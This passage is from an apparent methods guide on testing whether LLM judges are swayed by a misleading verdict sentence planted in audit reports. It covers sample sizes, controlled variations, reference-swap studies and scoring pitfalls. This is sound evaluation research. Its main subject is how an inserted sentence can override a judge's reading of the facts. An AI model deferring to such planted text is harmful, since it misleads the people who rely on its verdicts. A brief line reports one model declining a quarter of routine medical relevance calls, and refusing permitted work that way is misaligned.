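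Among the judges that met the 90% bar, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better answer and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant passage. More than half of the coherence effect disappeared when the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low". A 1-to-10 score in the audit would therefore probably be less stable than a pass/fail verdict.

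### Counting reports, not calls

Asking a judge about the same report a thousand times measures its response to that report very precisely, but doesn't show how it responds to other reports. The effect of a sentence can vary a good deal between documents, so the sample size is the number of documents, not the number of calls.

Suppose the sentence effect varies between reports with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a single measurement of it varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points. With n reports and m runs of each version, the standard error of the average effect is

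√(30² / n + 40² / (nm))

More runs shrink only the second term:

| Reports | Runs of each version | Total measurements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.3 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |

Two hundred measurements on 200 reports are more useful than five thousand on 50. A few repetitions are still necessary to estimate how often the judgment flips by chance, but after that the money is better spent on new reports.

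The analysis has to follow the same structure. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) runs each claim three times and calculates the share of runs that gave each verdict before averaging across claims. To get an interval, the experimenter can resample whole reports with replacement, keeping all eight versions of each report together. Kapetanovic and colleagues resampled their 20 texts with replacement, also as whole texts.

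Reports can also be related to each other. If fifty are variations on five templates, the effective sample size may be closer to five. JudgeSense drew its 250 relevance items from only 50 search topics, though resampling by topic didn't change its conclusions. Judges from one company aren't independent either. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for that, their standard errors grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and two of their four effects no longer clearly exceeded 2 points, which they had set as the smallest effect that mattered.

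### Varying one more thing

Once the basic test shows an effect, further versions can help explain it. Each variation should appear with both sets of facts and should change only one property:

| Variation | What it isolates | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Put the sentence before the results, after them or in the instructions | Whether location gives it weight | The apparent speaker |
| Credit it to an auditor, a trainee, an earlier judge or nobody | Deference to a source | The wording and the verdict |
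| Write "may have performed well" or "clearly performed well" | Sensitivity to the speaker's confidence | The source |
| Add irrelevant pages to the report | Difficulty of finding the facts | The results and the distance between sentence and question |
| Change the number of failed checks | How much evidence it takes to outweigh the sentence | The sentence and the standard |
| Delete the sentence or replace it with a neutral one | Whether the stated verdict matters, or just the presence of a sentence | Everything else |

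Testing these properties in every combination takes more versions, but it shows which ones matter when several change together in practice. In one part of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a study of judges that look for errors in generated text, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) crossed four kinds of input. Showing the judge the source document raised the share of real errors it found by 32.2 percentage points. Stating the requirements reduced false alarms the most, and showing the question improved neither measure. Testing the judge only with all four inputs at once would have shown an improvement but not which inputs caused it.

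Their results also show why long documents need their own baseline. Placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points, even without a misleading sentence. A plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source did more harm, raising false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Lengthening an audit report with pages about another supplier could cause similar confusion, so blander material, such as a description of the audit method, would be safer.

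Changing the number of failed checks gives the most informative results. A judge that applies the standard should switch from rejecting to accepting at six passes, with or without the sentence. If the sentence makes it switch at four, the sentence has the same effect as two more passes. For the invented judge that adds up evidence, it equals three more passes, because a supplier with two passes and the sentence is as likely to be accepted as one with five passes and no sentence. An effect stated in passes is easier to understand than a change in log-odds, and a buyer can see at once that three is too much.

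None of these variations shows whether the judge misread the facts or read them correctly and set them aside, so the experimenter can also ask for the number of passes before the verdict. A judge that writes "two" and then accepts the supplier has counted correctly and overridden the count. A judge that writes "six" has miscounted, perhaps because the sentence biased its count toward a pass. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) uses a similar check on claims with mixed evidence. Judges listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict. When they wrongly chose one side, their lists usually included evidence for the other. This was less common for two open-weight judges, occurring in 27 of 58 cases for one and 13 of 37 for the other. Asking for the list changes the task, so the result may not apply to a judge that gives its verdict straight away.

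### When the judge already knows the answer

Besides the facts in the report and the sentence, the judge also has what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when that knowledge conflicts with the supplied text.

Researchers took questions with a reference answer and replaced the reference with a wrong one. In one example, a plausible swap replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, and a random swap replaced him with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. For each question, thirteen judges then marked two answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the swapped reference. They saw each answer with each reference, which gives four combinations. The right verdict depends only on whether the answer matches the reference the judge was given.

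The drop in accuracy was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Random swap: original reference | Swapped reference | Plausible swap: original reference | Swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 30B (thinking) | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
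| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Llama did worse than guessing on a task that amounts to comparing two names or terms. Most of the errors were on answers that matched the swapped reference, which the judges often marked as incorrect. With swapped references, a judge that accepts an answer only if it agrees with both the reference and the judge's own knowledge would reject everything and score exactly 50%. GPT-4o's 49.8% looks much like the score of such a judge. GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3 did far better, so the problem may be much smaller in current judges.

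Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the random SciQ swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Step-by-step reasoning increased the SciQ drop to 66.2 points, but reduced the drop on PopQA, which is mostly "who" questions, from 27.1 to 15.7 points.

To show that the judges' own knowledge caused the gap between original and swapped references, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the swapped reference. The gap nearly vanished. They conclude that judges follow a reference when it agrees with what they believe. But the original reference now contradicted the judge's answer, so a judge that relied on its beliefs should have done worse with the original. It did about equally well with both, likely because judges hold weak beliefs about questions they get wrong. The drop from swapping references was also smaller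 for facts that change quickly, which judges presumably know less well, than for facts that never change. Judges seem to depart from the supplied text mainly when their own knowledge is strong.

This matters for any test that reverses the facts in a real document. Suppose an experimenter rewrites a famous drug trial so that the drug fails, but the judge's training data showed that the drug works. The judge may recommend the drug in both versions. F then falls, and the share of conflict items where the verdict matches the sentence rises, even if the sentence has no effect. With F = 0.2 and S = 0, the formula gives 40%.

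Invented suppliers avoid most of this problem. Another safeguard is to remove the facts and see whether the judge still reaches a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives two judges evidence that belongs to other claims, so the right response is that the claim can't be decided. The smaller judge still reached a verdict on 43 of 300 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the reference label. The larger judge reached a verdict on 21, and 17 matched. The judges may have known the answers or guessed from how the claims sounded, but the supplied evidence can't explain either result.

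### When "yes" changes its meaning

A scoring mistake can also make an effect appear where there is none. Bellibatlu and colleagues found such a mistake in an earlier version of JudgeSense. For most of its instructions on factual accuracy, "yes" meant that a statement was correct, but for one it meant that the text contained errors. The scoring program compared the words "yes" and "no" directly, so a judge that answered both kinds of question correctly looked as if it had contradicted itself.

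If one of five instructions is reversed in this way, it appears in four of the ten possible pairs. A perfect judge would therefore seem inconsistent 40% of the time, while one that always answered "yes" would seem perfectly consistent. Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with reversed questions by counting opposite answers as agreement.

The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which revealed the mistake. Real weaknesses usually vary between models, so a uniform rate suggests a problem with the test. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the figure and the data behind it. In the current version, all the instructions for a task ask for the same answers with the same meaning. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) claims more broadly that much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models on benchmark questions comes from rigid scoring methods rather than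 from the models.

For the audit, the simplest solution is to ask "Does the supplier meet the standard?" in all eight versions. If the experimenter also wants to ask whether the supplier fails, the program should convert every answer to "accept" or "reject" before comparing them.

Some replies won't contain a usable verdict. In JudgeSense's relevance task, which used medical texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 24.7% of the calls, while Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none. Refusals and unreadable replies need separate counts because the summary sentence could change whether the judge answers. Dropping them would also mean that the table's columns cover different sets of reports.

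Bellibatlu and colleagues also recommend checking how well a rule that requires no understanding of the text would score. An earlier draft of their benchmark assigned the instructions in a pattern that gave away the answers, and the usual checks missed it. In the audit test, a rule based only on the last sentence and a rule that accepts every supplier should each be right on exactly half of the reports that state a verdict. If choosing the longer report beats 50%, the experimenter has probably used more words to describe the suppliers that pass.
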